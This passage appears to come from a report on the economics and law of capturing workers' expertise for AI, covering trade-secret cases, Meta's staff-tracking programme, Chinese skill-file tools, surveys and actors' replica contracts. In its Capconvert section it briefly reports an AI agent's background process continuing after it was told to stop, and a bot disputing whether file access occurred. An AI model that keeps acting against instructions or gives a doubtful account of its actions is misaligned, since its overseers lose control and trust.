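The landmark case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*. William Redmond, who managed sports drinks at PepsiCo, accepted a job in 1994 at Quaker, which owned Gatorade and Snapple. He had no noncompete, and his agreement with Quaker forbade him to disclose other companies' secrets. A court nonetheless barred him that December from taking the job until the following May, and a federal appeals court upheld the order. It reasoned that he would rely on PepsiCo's plans for pricing, distribution and marketing unless he had an "uncanny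 ability to compartmentalize information".

Other states differ, and California has long rejected the doctrine. Under the federal act of 2016, a court that restricts someone's employment must base the restriction on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows (Casino, Landman and Patel, 2020).

Contigiani and colleagues followed 353,889 American inventors from 1976 to 2003 and compared those in states whose courts adopted the doctrine with those elsewhere, before and after each ruling. They counted each inventor's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often.

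| Comparison | Change in citation-weighted patents |
|---|---|
| Inventors two to four years after their state adopted the doctrine | Down 4 to 6 per cent |
| The same inventors after five years | Similar, but no longer statistically significant |
| Illinois after *PepsiCo*, against seven other Midwestern states | Down 7 per cent |
| Inventors in states that rejected the doctrine | No significant change |
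| Whole states that adopted the doctrine | Down about 25 per cent |

The last figure is the least reliable. With the same controls, the estimated fall in patents was about as large in states that rejected the doctrine, so something else was probably reducing patents in both groups. Contigiani and colleagues warn against reading much into the state-level result for rejections. The inventor-level estimates are more reliable, but they depend on inventors whose state's position changed while they were in the data. Two years after a ruling, there were about 23,500 such inventors, in only a few states.

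Part of the fall could have come from companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them. To check, the researchers looked separately at products with few components, such as chemicals. A firm that makes these products is reluctant to give up what may be its only patent, so it should rarely switch to secrecy. Citations per patent still fell by about 5 per cent for these inventions, and did not change for complex products such as electronics. Switching to secrecy therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

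Contigiani and colleagues then tried to separate two other causes. If inventors who stayed put had been meeting fewer new ideas, their patents should have combined technologies in less unusual ways, but this did not happen. For simpler products, however, later inventors used the patents in a wider range of fields. On a scale from 0 to 1, this range rose by about 0.03 from an average of 0.44. They interpret the rise as inventors moving towards work that would impress employers in other industries, where the doctrine does not apply.

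They acknowledge that this is not a sharp test. It still supports the idea that people put less effort into skills whose return an employer can block. It also resembles the shift in Chequer and colleagues' model towards skills that data cannot replace. They also cite Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2013), who found that stronger protection against wrongful dismissal increased innovation by reducing the threat of hold-up by employers.

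In their study of noncompetes, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei attributed much of the fall in patents to ideas moving less between firms, but Contigiani and colleagues found no sign of this. Png's result is easier to reconcile with Contigiani's, because employers decide how much to spend on R&D and inventors decide how hard to try. A company could therefore spend more on research while its inventors produced slightly less valuable patents.

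Firms now claim more trade secrets. Hussinger (2026), in *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?*, finds that more companies in both services and manufacturing reported having trade secrets after the federal act. *Can You Keep a Secret?* finds that companies also rely more on secrecy after states ban noncompetes, although the number of trade secret lawsuits eventually falls. States that endorse the inevitable disclosure doctrine see more lawsuits over both noncompetes and trade secrets.

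### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Companies filed 1,552 trade secret cases in federal courts in 2025, about 20 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since the federal act took effect, according to Beck Reed Riden. Several recent cases involve AI and give some idea of how courts distinguish a company's trade secrets from a worker's own knowledge.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of obtaining secrets from former xAI staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to reveal confidential information. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).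 This is reassuring for workers, because their experience has little market value if they cannot describe it in an interview.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, relies on much more specific conduct. Apple alleges that OpenAI systematically solicited confidential information from current and former employees (Axios' *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets* (2026)). According to Beck Reed Riden's account of the complaint, Apple also claims that one of its former engineers downloaded dozens of files after leaving and that an OpenAI executive told candidates to bring actual parts to interviews. If a court accepts these allegations, it will not need to decide where a worker's skill ends and a trade secret begins.

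A Texas case is closer to the capture of workers' judgement because the alleged secrets include methods of teaching a machine. CreateAI, once a pioneer in driverless trucks, accuses a firm founded by its former chief executive of taking technology that includes its methods for categorising and labelling road data. Brown (2026) discusses the appeals court's September 2026 decision in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* and observes that know-how developed at great cost for one generation of machine learning may be worth much less to someone building the next. If so, secrecy claims over captured expertise may matter for only a few years, though those could be the years when a departing worker most needs to use that expertise.

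The most relevant case for people who build their own AI tools is *Capconvert v. Brown*, in California. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, sued a former employee who had started a competing company. The court first issued a temporary order barring him from using any AI agent developed, trained or prompted with Capconvert's information, or with reference to it. On 26 May 2026 it issued a preliminary injunction, after finding that Capconvert was likely to win (Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026)).

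The defendant said that he had told his agent to stop work but that a background process kept running. In July a magistrate judge held that he had violated the court's order because he had a duty not to use any agent that had previously used the data (Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026)). According to Tushnet's *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026), the record includes a prompt apparently warning an agent never to open Capconvert's files, and another bot reportedly disputed whether such access had occurred.

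All of these plaintiffs are companies that claim to have lost information when people left. There is no comparable body of cases in which workers object that a company kept their know-how after they left.

### A departing analyst

Suppose the loan analyst leaves for a rival lender after three years. She wrote a dozen skill files that guide her employer's AI agents through loan applications. She also keeps prompts in a personal chatbot account, some from before she took the job. She signed an agreement on confidentiality and ownership of her work, but no noncompete.

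| What she has made or learned | Likely position under US law | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at judging loans and instructing AI | She may use it anywhere | Where skill ends and a secret method begins |
| Skill files on company systems | The lender owns them, and can claim secrecy if it restricted access | Whether a file of common advice is secret at all |
| The same method, rewritten from memory | Copyright does not stop her, but trade secret law may | Whether the method is part of her general skill |
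| Prompts she wrote before the job | She keeps them | Versions she improved using company documents |
| Prompts she wrote for work in her own account | Probably the lender's | Whether writing them was part of her job |
| The chatbot's memory of her work | She must leave confidential information behind | Whether she can keep what it learned about her own style |
| The model trained on her corrections | The lender keeps using it | Whether she has any claim |

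The skill files are the simplest item, and she should leave them behind. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026) describes prompts and prompt libraries as strong candidates for protection when a company has invested in developing them, hidden them from third parties and controlled access internally. The lender's claim to secrecy would be weak if it had kept the files in a folder open to every contractor, but copying them could still get her into trouble under her confidentiality agreement.

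Rewriting a method from memory is harder to judge. Akerman expects courts to ask whether new material derives from a secret, even if no wording matches, but notes that courts have not yet ruled directly on AI-generated summaries. A checklist step such as comparing declared revenue with bank deposits is ordinary lending practice. A threshold that the lender found by testing 50,000 of its own loans is probably a secret, even if she ran the test. Most of what she knows falls between these two cases. Murphy (2021), in *How Can A Departing Employee Misappropriate Their Own Creative Outputs*, proposes extending the general-skill exclusion to an employee's own creative work, but courts have not adopted that rule.

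Whether she can keep her personal prompts depends on how she used them. An old prompt that tells a chatbot to list the weaknesses in a set of accounts is hers. If she spent three years improving it by pasting in the lender's files, the rival could face a lawsuit over it. The Capconvert order shows that a judge may bar a person from using an entire agent because of what went into it, without separating the skill in it from the secrets. The order was temporary and addressed one set of facts, so it is not a general rule about what departing workers may keep.

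A worker's AI account can also be evidence. In November 2026 the hospitality platform Dorsia accused a former engineer of using a company-paid Claude account to plan a move to a rival and ignoring the chatbot's warnings about taking confidential information, according to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*.

If an AI model drafted the skill files from recordings of her work, nobody may own the wording, because copyright protects only what a human creates. The lender could still keep the files secret. Beck Reed Riden thinks the company that deploys the AI is the most likely owner of a secret that the AI produces, although no reported case had decided the question by April 2026. The analyst would then have even less basis for claiming the files as hers, because she contributed the judgement but wrote none of the text.

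Her legal position also depends on where she lives. An Illinois court might delay her new job if she knew the lender's confidential plans for the coming year, but a California court would not delay it merely because of what she knows. Minnesota's statute voids any noncompete signed since July 2023 but preserves confidentiality agreements, so the lender there would sue over the files. In Germany, she could also ask what personal data the lender holds about her, and her works council might have negotiated limits on the system before it went live.

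Because the analyst knows all this in advance, she has a legal reason as well as an economic one to withhold know-how. The lender would find it hard to identify what she keeps in her head as a secret, but it could show a judge a skill file she wrote, which is a dated, confidential document. She could write the files correctly but leave out the reasons behind the steps. The lender might make this less tempting by agreeing with her, before she starts, which parts of the method she may reuse elsewhere. It would give up little if the method is ordinary lending practice, and more if it is the 50,000-loan threshold.

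## Reports and surveys from workplaces that record staff

Journalists have described workplaces where employers asked staff for skill files like the loan analyst's, or recorded their work without asking, and some staff resisted. These workers had more at stake than the participants in the experiments because their own employers were building the systems. But journalists mostly write about workplaces with disputes, so their stories don't reliably show how common resistance is.

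### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

On 21 April 2026, Meta told staff that it was installing tracking software on its US employees' computers to gather training data for AI. *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), a Reuters story on Allwork.Space, reports that the software, called the Model Capability Initiative, would capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on a list of work apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots. Meta wanted AI agents that could use a computer unaided, but its models still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. The research scientist who announced the tool wrote that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

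Copying workers' knowledge of how to use a dropdown menu should not weaken their bargaining position, because that skill doesn't earn anyone a higher wage. Meta's wider plan went further. The day before the announcement, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote to staff about a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and people direct and review them. The agents would improve by learning from the cases where a person had felt the need to step in. A record of when an expert overrules an agent captures some of her judgement, and Meta confirmed that MCI data would feed this plan. It also said that it would use the data only to train models, not to assess staff performance.

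In leaked audio of a company meeting, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave staff another reason for recording them. He said that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. On this view, the value of the records depends on whose work is recorded, as it did for the support assistant trained on top agents' chats.

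Meta staff could not opt out of the programme on a work laptop. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the programme excluded Europe because of its privacy laws and worker protections. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled.

The Reuters journalist Paul (2026) reported that on 12 May, about a week before the layoffs began, flyers appeared in Meta's meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet-paper dispensers. The flyers read "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" and pointed staff to a petition. TNW's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) adds that the flyers cited the US law protecting workers' right to organise, and that British staff had started a union drive.

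Reported signature counts range from more than 1,500 to more than 1,800. The higher figure is about 2.3 per cent of the 78,865 people Meta employed before the layoffs. The share was probably higher among US employees, whom the software was meant to record.

Meta made its first concessions on 2 June. *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) describes a memo by Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division. Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions. Kasriel's team had also reduced the drain on laptop batteries, after staff complained that the software made their home internet usage spike. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that opponents replied that Zuckerberg should scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever".

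About three weeks later, a Meta engineer found that anyone inside the company could open the data. WIRED saw a security notice listing 45,000 exposed database tables, which included private conversations and performance data. Bosworth told staff that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review. Meta said it had no sign that employees had improperly accessed the data, but paused the programme while it investigated (WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*).

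Meta's programme was still suspended in mid-September. Business Standard reports that Meta had not cancelled it and had indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed. Meta had not said whether it used the data to train any model, so employees could not tell whether two months of their work had already gone into one. For the same reason, they would find it hard to check a promise not to train on staff records.

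### Engineers told to write training problems

Meta also tried to capture expertise by moving roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers into a new unit to write coding puzzles and other problems that its models could not yet solve. The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026) reports that most of them learned of this by email and had to join the unit or leave the company. Six weeks later Meta told them it would "defer to each individual's choice".

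The staff complained mainly about the work itself, which they called soul-crushing. It resembled what contractors at data-labelling firms do for a fraction of the pay. They had less reason to fear that a model would copy something only they knew, since thousands of colleagues were writing similar problems.

Meta kept recording its employees' computers for two months despite the petition, and stopped only when the data leaked internally. It dropped compulsory problem-writing within six weeks, without a leak. One likely reason for the difference is that a bored or resentful engineer can easily write poor problems, while the recording software works whatever the employee thinks of it. But the two programmes overlapped, and Bosworth had told staff that morale was among the worst it had ever been, so anger about one probably made the other harder to defend.

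### What Meta's staff objected to

Workers can oppose recording for reasons unrelated to the value of their skills. Someone who does not want her employer to see her medical appointments would object even if AI could never do her job. The economic models are relevant only to the objections that the system will take workers' jobs or reduce what their skills earn.

| Objection | How Meta's staff expressed it | What might answer it |
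|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | The software could capture passwords, immigration documents, card details, health information and users' data | Filters, pauses, secure storage |
| Nuisance | It drained batteries and used up home internet data | Better software |
| Lack of consent | One engineer called it an invasion of privacy and exploitation | A right to refuse |
| Job loss | Some feared that Meta would use the data to build replacements | A binding promise about jobs |
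| Lower return on skill | Hardly at all | Payment or a share in the system |

Staff wrote mostly about privacy. In *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, they complained that nobody gave them a completed privacy review when they asked which ones had taken place. Bosworth had told staff that the project had completed a review. After the data exposure, one employee wrote "I am incensed" and complained that Meta had not locked down the data as promised (Quartz (2026)).

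Staff may still have cared more about their jobs than the petition suggests. Managers have reason to take arguments about security and regulatory risk seriously, and American law gives workers little claim over captured know-how, so even staff who feared replacement had good reason to lead with privacy. Meta's June concessions covered only privacy, nuisance and control over when recording took place. Opponents may have rejected them because they also wanted protection for their jobs. They may equally have done so because they did not trust Meta to keep the data safe, a worry that the exposure proved right.

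The layoffs make the motives harder to separate. Employees who expected to lose their jobs in a week might have protested against any new demand from management. British staff began their union drive even though Meta had said the recording applied to US employees, so the recording of their own work was probably not their only grievance. However, TNW's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that the software was collecting considerably more data on EU employees than Meta had acknowledged.

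The form of the protest fits the models because, as in the three-worker example, one person who pauses the recording protects nothing, and only collective refusal could make a difference. But people who cared only about privacy would also have organised a petition. The press accounts also describe open protest, whereas workers in Gans and Landry's model obstruct quietly.

### Skill files and digital replicas in China

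In China, much of the argument has been about skill files. Some employers have begun to require staff to write them, according to The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026). Chinese workers often call this "distilling" a person, after the technique of training one AI model on another's output.

Workers have described several forms of the practice in interviews. Caixin Global's *When employees leave, their AI clones carry on working* (2026) describes Xu Kejia, a Stanford student who interned at a large Chinese technology company. She expected to write animation scripts, but her job was to teach AI to write them with a human feel, which often took longer than writing them herself. A software engineer at a cloud provider in Seattle said that colleagues' experience had gone into AI skills for reviewing code. Li Yao, a former video editor, discovered that her old employer was using an AI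 copy of her voice in advertisements after she resigned.

Li's complaint is about her identity more than her judgement. She spends her evenings looking for the advertisements and reporting them, but the company soon replaces those the platforms delete.

City News Service's *The employee quit but her AI clone didn't* reports that a human-resources specialist in Shandong province, whose digital replica remained after she quit, called it "kind of fun". Her reaction is broadly consistent with the models, because a copy that an employer makes when a worker leaves can no longer reduce her wage at that employer, though it could reduce her successor's.

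The best-known example of distilling a worker is colleague.skill, an open-source program that turns a person's work messages and documents into a skill file. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built it on a whim in under four hours (Jiang, in *Colleague Skill*). Zhou said it was meant to help when a colleague quits and leaves behind "a mountain of unmaintained docs". More than 6,600 users of the code-sharing site GitHub starred the project in its first five days.

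Most of what followed was satire. People made skills for bosses and former partners, and others claimed to have distilled Steve Jobs and the Buddha. One popular joke ran, "My skill has been uploaded, and my desk has been cleared." Such jokes show that many young workers found it plausible that their own records could replace them, but they are not evidence that any employer used colleague.skill to replace someone. The project's stars are also weak evidence of use, because starring a project takes one click.

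The copies may also be poor. After the education consultant Zhang Xuefeng died in March 2026, several developers built simulators from Zhang's interviews and writings. According to The World of Chinese, the developers estimated the resemblance at 50 to 60 per cent, although Zhang had left an unusually large public record.

The fear of losing one's job to AI has a firmer basis. A manager in Beijing asked the programmer Fei Zhaojun whether AI could soon replace people in coding jobs, and two weeks later the company laid Fei off with about 160 colleagues (AP's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026)). This does not show that the company had copied their work, because AI that needs no data from workers could have led to the same decision.

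### Tools for holding expertise back

Within days of colleague.skill's success, the AI product manager Deng Xiaoxian released an "anti-distillation" tool in reply. It is meant to let employees hand in documents that look complete but leave out the valuable part of their know-how. Caixin Global reports that the tool attracted more than 4 million views. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, is meant to help workers identify the skills that are hardest to replace, such as critical judgement, so they can keep those and hand over standard procedures.

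Deng's reasons, which cover both job loss and the lost return on skill, are closer to the economic models than anything in the Meta petition. Deng objected to companies that turn people into skill files, "strip them of their jobs" and keep using the files without paying them (China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*). Withholding only what is hardest to replace also makes sense in the model by Cullen and colleagues, where a worker's later pay depends on the part of her skill that the AI lacks.

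Like thinner documentation, a hollow document does not necessarily lower the worker's own output. It harms the colleagues who later rely on it and the employer that believes it has preserved her expertise. The 4 million views suggest curiosity, but they do not show how many people handed in such documents, whether their managers noticed, or how much the documents harmed the companies. An employer that also keeps a worker's messages and corrections could recover some of what the document leaves out.

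Workers may turn to these tools because the law offers them little protection. Caixin Global reports that Chinese courts have begun to rule that a company cannot unilaterally change someone's employment just because it has upgraded to AI. China's Personal Information Protection Law limits employers to processing the data they need to manage staff. But an employee who sues has to show that the company trained a model on her data specifically, which is extremely difficult. Chen Tianhao, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, argues that tacit knowledge developed at work should in principle belong to the worker, and that employment contracts should define who may use it.

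### Surveys of people who hoard knowledge

In September 2026, several news stories suggested that workers were hiding their expertise from AI on a large scale. Fast Company's *More than a third of workers say they’re hoarding expertise* (2026) attributed this in its headline to workers' fear of the AI agents "they're being asked to train". Michelle (2026), in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement*, linked it to fears that companies could use workers' knowledge to train AI.

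The figure in Fast Company's headline matches a survey that Adaptavist, a technology consultancy, published in November 2025. The survey covered 4,000 knowledge workers in Britain, the United States, Germany and Canada. According to Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025), 35 per cent were "gatekeeping" knowledge to protect their job security, and 38 per cent were reluctant to train others in areas they considered personal strengths.

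The reported motive for gatekeeping became more specific as the story spread. Adaptavist linked gatekeeping to worries about AI's effect on skills and job security, in a passage quoted in HRD's *Employees 'gatekeeping' knowledge amid AI-driven job insecurity*. Information Age's *Knowledge gatekeeping now rife in the workplace* described people hoarding expertise because they feared AI would replace their roles. By September 2026, the reported fear was of agents that the workers themselves were training. Yet Adaptavist published its results months before Meta's programme and colleague.skill, and the behaviour it reported was mainly keeping knowledge from colleagues.

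This still matters for capture, because an AI system that learns from shared documents learns less when people write less down. But there is no earlier figure to compare with the 35 per cent, and a 2015 survey might have found a similar share. Adaptavist sells technology consulting, so it has an interest in reporting that companies handle digital change badly.

Gallup surveys a representative panel of employed Americans. In most of its surveys between 2023 and early 2026, about 3 to 4 per cent of workers thought their job very likely to disappear within five years because of new technology, automation or AI. Even if all of them hoarded knowledge, they would make up only about a tenth of a group of hoarders as large as Adaptavist's. The rest would be guarding against a risk they thought less likely, or against something other than AI. The comparison is rough because Gallup's panel includes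 manual and service workers, while Adaptavist surveyed only knowledge workers.

A survey that Fortune (2026) reported in April also suggests that workers have mixed motives for sabotaging their company's AI. Among those who admitted to it, 30 per cent cited fear that AI would take their job.

### Hidden use of AI

Some workers hide how they use AI, which can also keep know-how from their employer. A clerk who has found prompts that reduce an afternoon's work to an hour has the same reason for secrecy as Taylor's workman with a better method, and may also fear that her manager will cut the team.

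Trattner (2026) makes this argument in *The question behind AI panic* and cites a survey by the workplace AI company Glean of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who mostly work on computers. Ipsos polled more than 1,500 British workers for The Guardian (*UK workers wary of AI despite Starmer’s push to increase uptake*). Propeller Insights surveyed 2,037 working Americans for the software company WalkMe (Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI*, 2026). The consultancy Acceleration Agency surveyed 1,000 full-time American workers (HRD's *Many workers fear AI dependency more than job loss*).

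| Survey | What workers reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Glean | Hid how much AI helped them (asked of those it helped) | 36 per cent |
| Ipsos for The Guardian | Did not discuss their AI use with bosses or senior colleagues | 33 per cent |
| WalkMe | Passed off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5 per cent, down from 48.7 a year earlier |
| Acceleration Agency | Kept AI tools or workflows secret from colleagues or supervisors | 17 per cent |

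Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between the figures. The Ipsos figure includes anyone who has never mentioned a chatbot to their boss, even if they would happily talk about it, while keeping a workflow secret is deliberate.

These answers also mix fear of replacement with embarrassment. In the Ipsos poll, a quarter of people believed colleagues would question their ability if they shared how they used AI, and close to half saw AI as a way for people who are not very good at their jobs to get by. In Acceleration Agency's survey, 30 per cent said using AI had felt like cheating. Embarrassment should fade as AI becomes normal at work, whereas the fear of looking replaceable should grow as AI improves. The fall in WalkMe's figure therefore suggests that embarrassment was a large part of why people passed off AI work as their own, although they may also have become less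 willing to admit it.

Acceleration Agency's survey also found that two-thirds of respondents worried that AI was eroding their writing skills, and 74 per cent were more concerned about becoming too dependent on AI than about falling behind in adopting it, according to SecurityBrief. One 32-year-old respondent feared that AI was "making me worse at the things that made me good at my job". The same loss of practice affected the endoscopists.

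Xu, an intern, is closer to the newcomer in the models. She was starting her career, doing work that might have taught her to write scripts, and came to believe that people who train AI could become obsolete themselves. To find out whether such beliefs reduce learning, researchers would have to ask people like her which skills they had stopped trying to learn, and whether they would have continued if their employer could not keep a copy of those skills.

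## Ways to pay workers for captured expertise

An employer could pay its workers for a copy of their skills. How much it would have to pay depends on what happens when someone refuses, and Cullen and colleagues compare three rules. Under a ban, employers may not train AI on work records. Under individual ownership, each worker can sell the use of her own records or refuse, in which case the firm has to train without hers. Under collective ownership, workers bargain together over both pay and data, and if the talks fail, the firm has neither its workers nor any of their records. American law mostly leaves the records with the employer, so any of these rules would be a change.

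### Ownership rules in the three-worker example

In the original three-worker example, the AI never outperformed a worker, so it created no gain to share. Suppose instead that a better system reaches 1.2 times the largest amount any worker reveals. As before, each worker can produce 100 per period or hide half at a cost of 5, and bargaining gives her half. If every worker reveals everything, AI quality is 120, so each job yields 100 in the first period and 120 in the second.

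A ban gives the same result as having no AI. Each worker earns 50 per period, or 100 in total.

Under individual ownership, each worker again earns 50 in the first period. In the second, she can refuse to work and withdraw her records. But the AI learns just as much from the other two workers' records, so her post still yields 120 without her. Because the firm loses nothing if she refuses, it pays her nothing. Her colleagues are in the same position, so each worker ends up with 50 in total, half of what she would earn without AI.

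Under collective ownership, if the workers refuse, the firm has no workers and no AI. The two sides therefore bargain over the whole 120 per job, and each worker gets 60 in the second period, bringing her total to 110.

| Who controls the records | AI quality | Worker's total | Firm's total per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use them (a ban) | – | 100 | 100 |
| The firm, and workers reveal everything | 120 | 50 | 170 |
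| The firm, and workers hide half | 60 | 42.5 | 102.5 |
| Each worker her own | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| All workers together | 120 | 110 | 110 |

Individual ownership of records does stop workers from hiding what they know. Suppose two of three workers each hide half. If the firm owns the records, the third hides half too, because revealing everything would cut her later wage from 20 to zero. If she owns her records, she can reveal everything and then threaten to withdraw them. AI quality would fall from 120 to 60, which would cost the firm 60 at her post and 20 at each of the other two. She gets half of that 100, or 50, whereas hiding would earn her 20 minus the cost of hiding. Each worker therefore reveals everything, and once all three have, none can charge for what she knows. Each sale strengthens the firm's position against the other two workers, and the seller does not bear that loss.

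Cullen and colleagues prove that individual ownership leaves workers worse off than no AI if there are at least three of them, they are equally skilled, and the AI could learn the same things from any of them. More bargaining power does not prevent this loss. In the example, workers who could claim all of the gains from bargaining would earn 200 without AI and 100 under individual ownership. Workers do somewhat better if each has something distinct to teach. If AI quality were 0.4 times the sum of what the three reveal, it would still reach 120, but each worker would earn 80 under individual ownership instead of 50.

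The firm does best when it owns the records and workers still reveal everything. If it expects them to hide half, it would rather let them own the records jointly, because it would get 110 instead of 102.5.

### What workers prefer

In their 2025 survey, Cullen and colleagues described the three rules to the participants who had watched the video about AI learning from work records. They did not ask the control group about the rules, because the descriptions alone would have told them that AI learns from these records.

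| Rule | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using work records for AI | 45.7% | 8.1% |
| Individual ownership | 63.8% | 6.5% |
| Collective ownership | 46.0% | 16.6% |

These figures come from a chart in the draft. The draft's text puts support for individual ownership at about 70 per cent. Individual ownership was the most popular rule on either figure, although in the model it is the one that can leave workers worse off than a ban would.

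The descriptions participants read covered who would decide and who would get paid, but not what would happen to wages. Someone who imagines selling her own records may not think about her colleagues selling theirs. Participants also read that under collective ownership they would have to divide the proceeds with their coworkers, which may explain why that rule met the most opposition.

Most people (69 per cent) would not take a pay cut to get a rule they liked. Almost 10 per cent would accept a cut of at least a tenth for individual ownership, compared with 8 per cent for collective ownership and 6 per cent for a ban. Half of the control group, asked about the current situation, agreed that an employer who pays for work should have the right to recordings of how the worker does it. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the 2026 version of the study again finds that workers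 favour individual ownership and that bargaining together would protect them better.

### Actors and their digital replicas

The most detailed contracts on copying workers are in film and television. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and other performers, went on strike for months in 2023 and won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Like a model trained on a support agent's chats, a replica lets the employer produce work without the worker, though it copies her voice or likeness more than her judgement.

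SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains the 2023 terms for scanning actors. A producer must normally give an actor 48 hours' notice before scanning her, and must get her signed consent separately from the standard terms. Time spent on the scan counts as work. Her consent covers only specific projects, and the producer must describe what the replica will do in each.

Payment for using an actor's replica depends on how long she would have worked in person. Suppose an actor who earns $3,000 a day films for three days, and the producer then uses her replica in scenes that would have taken two more. The producer owes her another $6,000, plus any residuals (payments for later showings) she would have earned by acting the scenes herself. If her rate is below the union's minimum for a day's work, the minimum applies. She gets nothing extra if her original fee would have covered those days. For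 use in a different film, the two sides negotiate a payment no lower than the daily minimum.

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains that the studio owns a digital replica of an actor made during a job but cannot use it on another project without the actor's consent and, in most cases, more pay. The union compares this to residuals, which are also payments tied to something the studio owns.

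An actor has the right to refuse a scan, but a producer may decline to hire anyone who does, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024). An actor who can easily be replaced therefore gains little from that right on her own. The minimum rates protect her better, because other actors can't work for less on a union production.

### The 2026 contract

The next contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, and members ratified it with more than 91 per cent approval (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes.

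| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica built from film footage, with no scan | No explicit rule | Same protection as a scanned replica |
| Replica that the producer did not create | Consent needed, but no minimum pay | At least the daily minimum, plus residuals |
| Replica used to dub a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from 1 July 2027 |
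| Use of a replica during a strike | Allowed if the actor had already consented to that use | Banned wherever the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Transfer to another company | Union's position was that the obligations go with the replica | Producer stays responsible unless the union approves the buyer |

The strike rule comes closest to collective ownership. In the model, collective ownership raises workers' pay because the firm cannot use their data when talks fail. A studio that could keep filming with replicas would have less to lose from a strike, so the rule protects the actors' position in later negotiations.

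Actors have weaker protection when AI learns from many of them at once. A "synthetic" is an AI-generated performer that resembles no recognisable person. Producers agreed not to use one in a human role unless they can show that it brings "significant additional value" over both a human actor and a replica of a real one. The contract does not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, although the union can seek damages larger than the pay a human would have received.

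Studios may also license performances to outside companies that train public AI systems. The Association of Talent Agents reports that the studio must then notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". Actors therefore have no veto over this use and no guaranteed share of the fee. The union's 2025 commercials contract goes further, requiring advertisers to get consent before training AI on performers' data. It also requires them to pay 1.5 times the session fee, plus the usual holding and use fees, when they use a replica to generate a performance (SAG-AFTRA).

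The difference between replicas and training licences fits the three-worker example. Only a star's own records can produce a replica of her, so she can charge for them individually. An AI system that learns acting in general from thousands of performances would work almost as well without any one of them, so only the union could refuse on a scale that would hurt the developer, and the film contract does not give it that power.

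### Other union agreements

Most other agreements on AI protect jobs, credit or working conditions instead of paying workers for captured skill. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the 2023 Writers Guild agreement bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay and from requiring writers to use AI. The paper also describes NewsGuild agreements that protect journalists' work and require human oversight of AI-assisted reporting. In Spain, the Riders Law entitles workers' representatives to information about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions.

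*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the 2023 writers' agreement left open whether studios may train models on writers' work. A studio could therefore honour every term on credit and pay and still train a model on the scripts. In Belgian banking and insurance, discussions on AI linked worker training to existing sector funds. Unlike a fee for old records, such a fund pays for learning new skills.

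### Experts hired by the hour

AI companies also buy judgement directly. Wolfe and Dangol (2026) studied five firms that supply expert data, analysing the firms' and chief executives' posts on X and 29 podcasts on which the executives appeared between June and December 2025. Rutgers, where Wolfe teaches, reports that AI laboratories now buy demonstrations of white-collar work, particularly in science, law, medicine and academic research. The data firms hire the experts as hourly contractors and sell the results to the laboratories.

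Consent is clearer when experts are hired to train AI than in most workplaces, because they know what the work is for and can turn it down. Pay often exceeds $75 an hour. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses data on more than 1,000 professionals from the platform micro1. They earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, though the premium varied. Experts stop being paid when the task ends, but the laboratory keeps the model they helped train.

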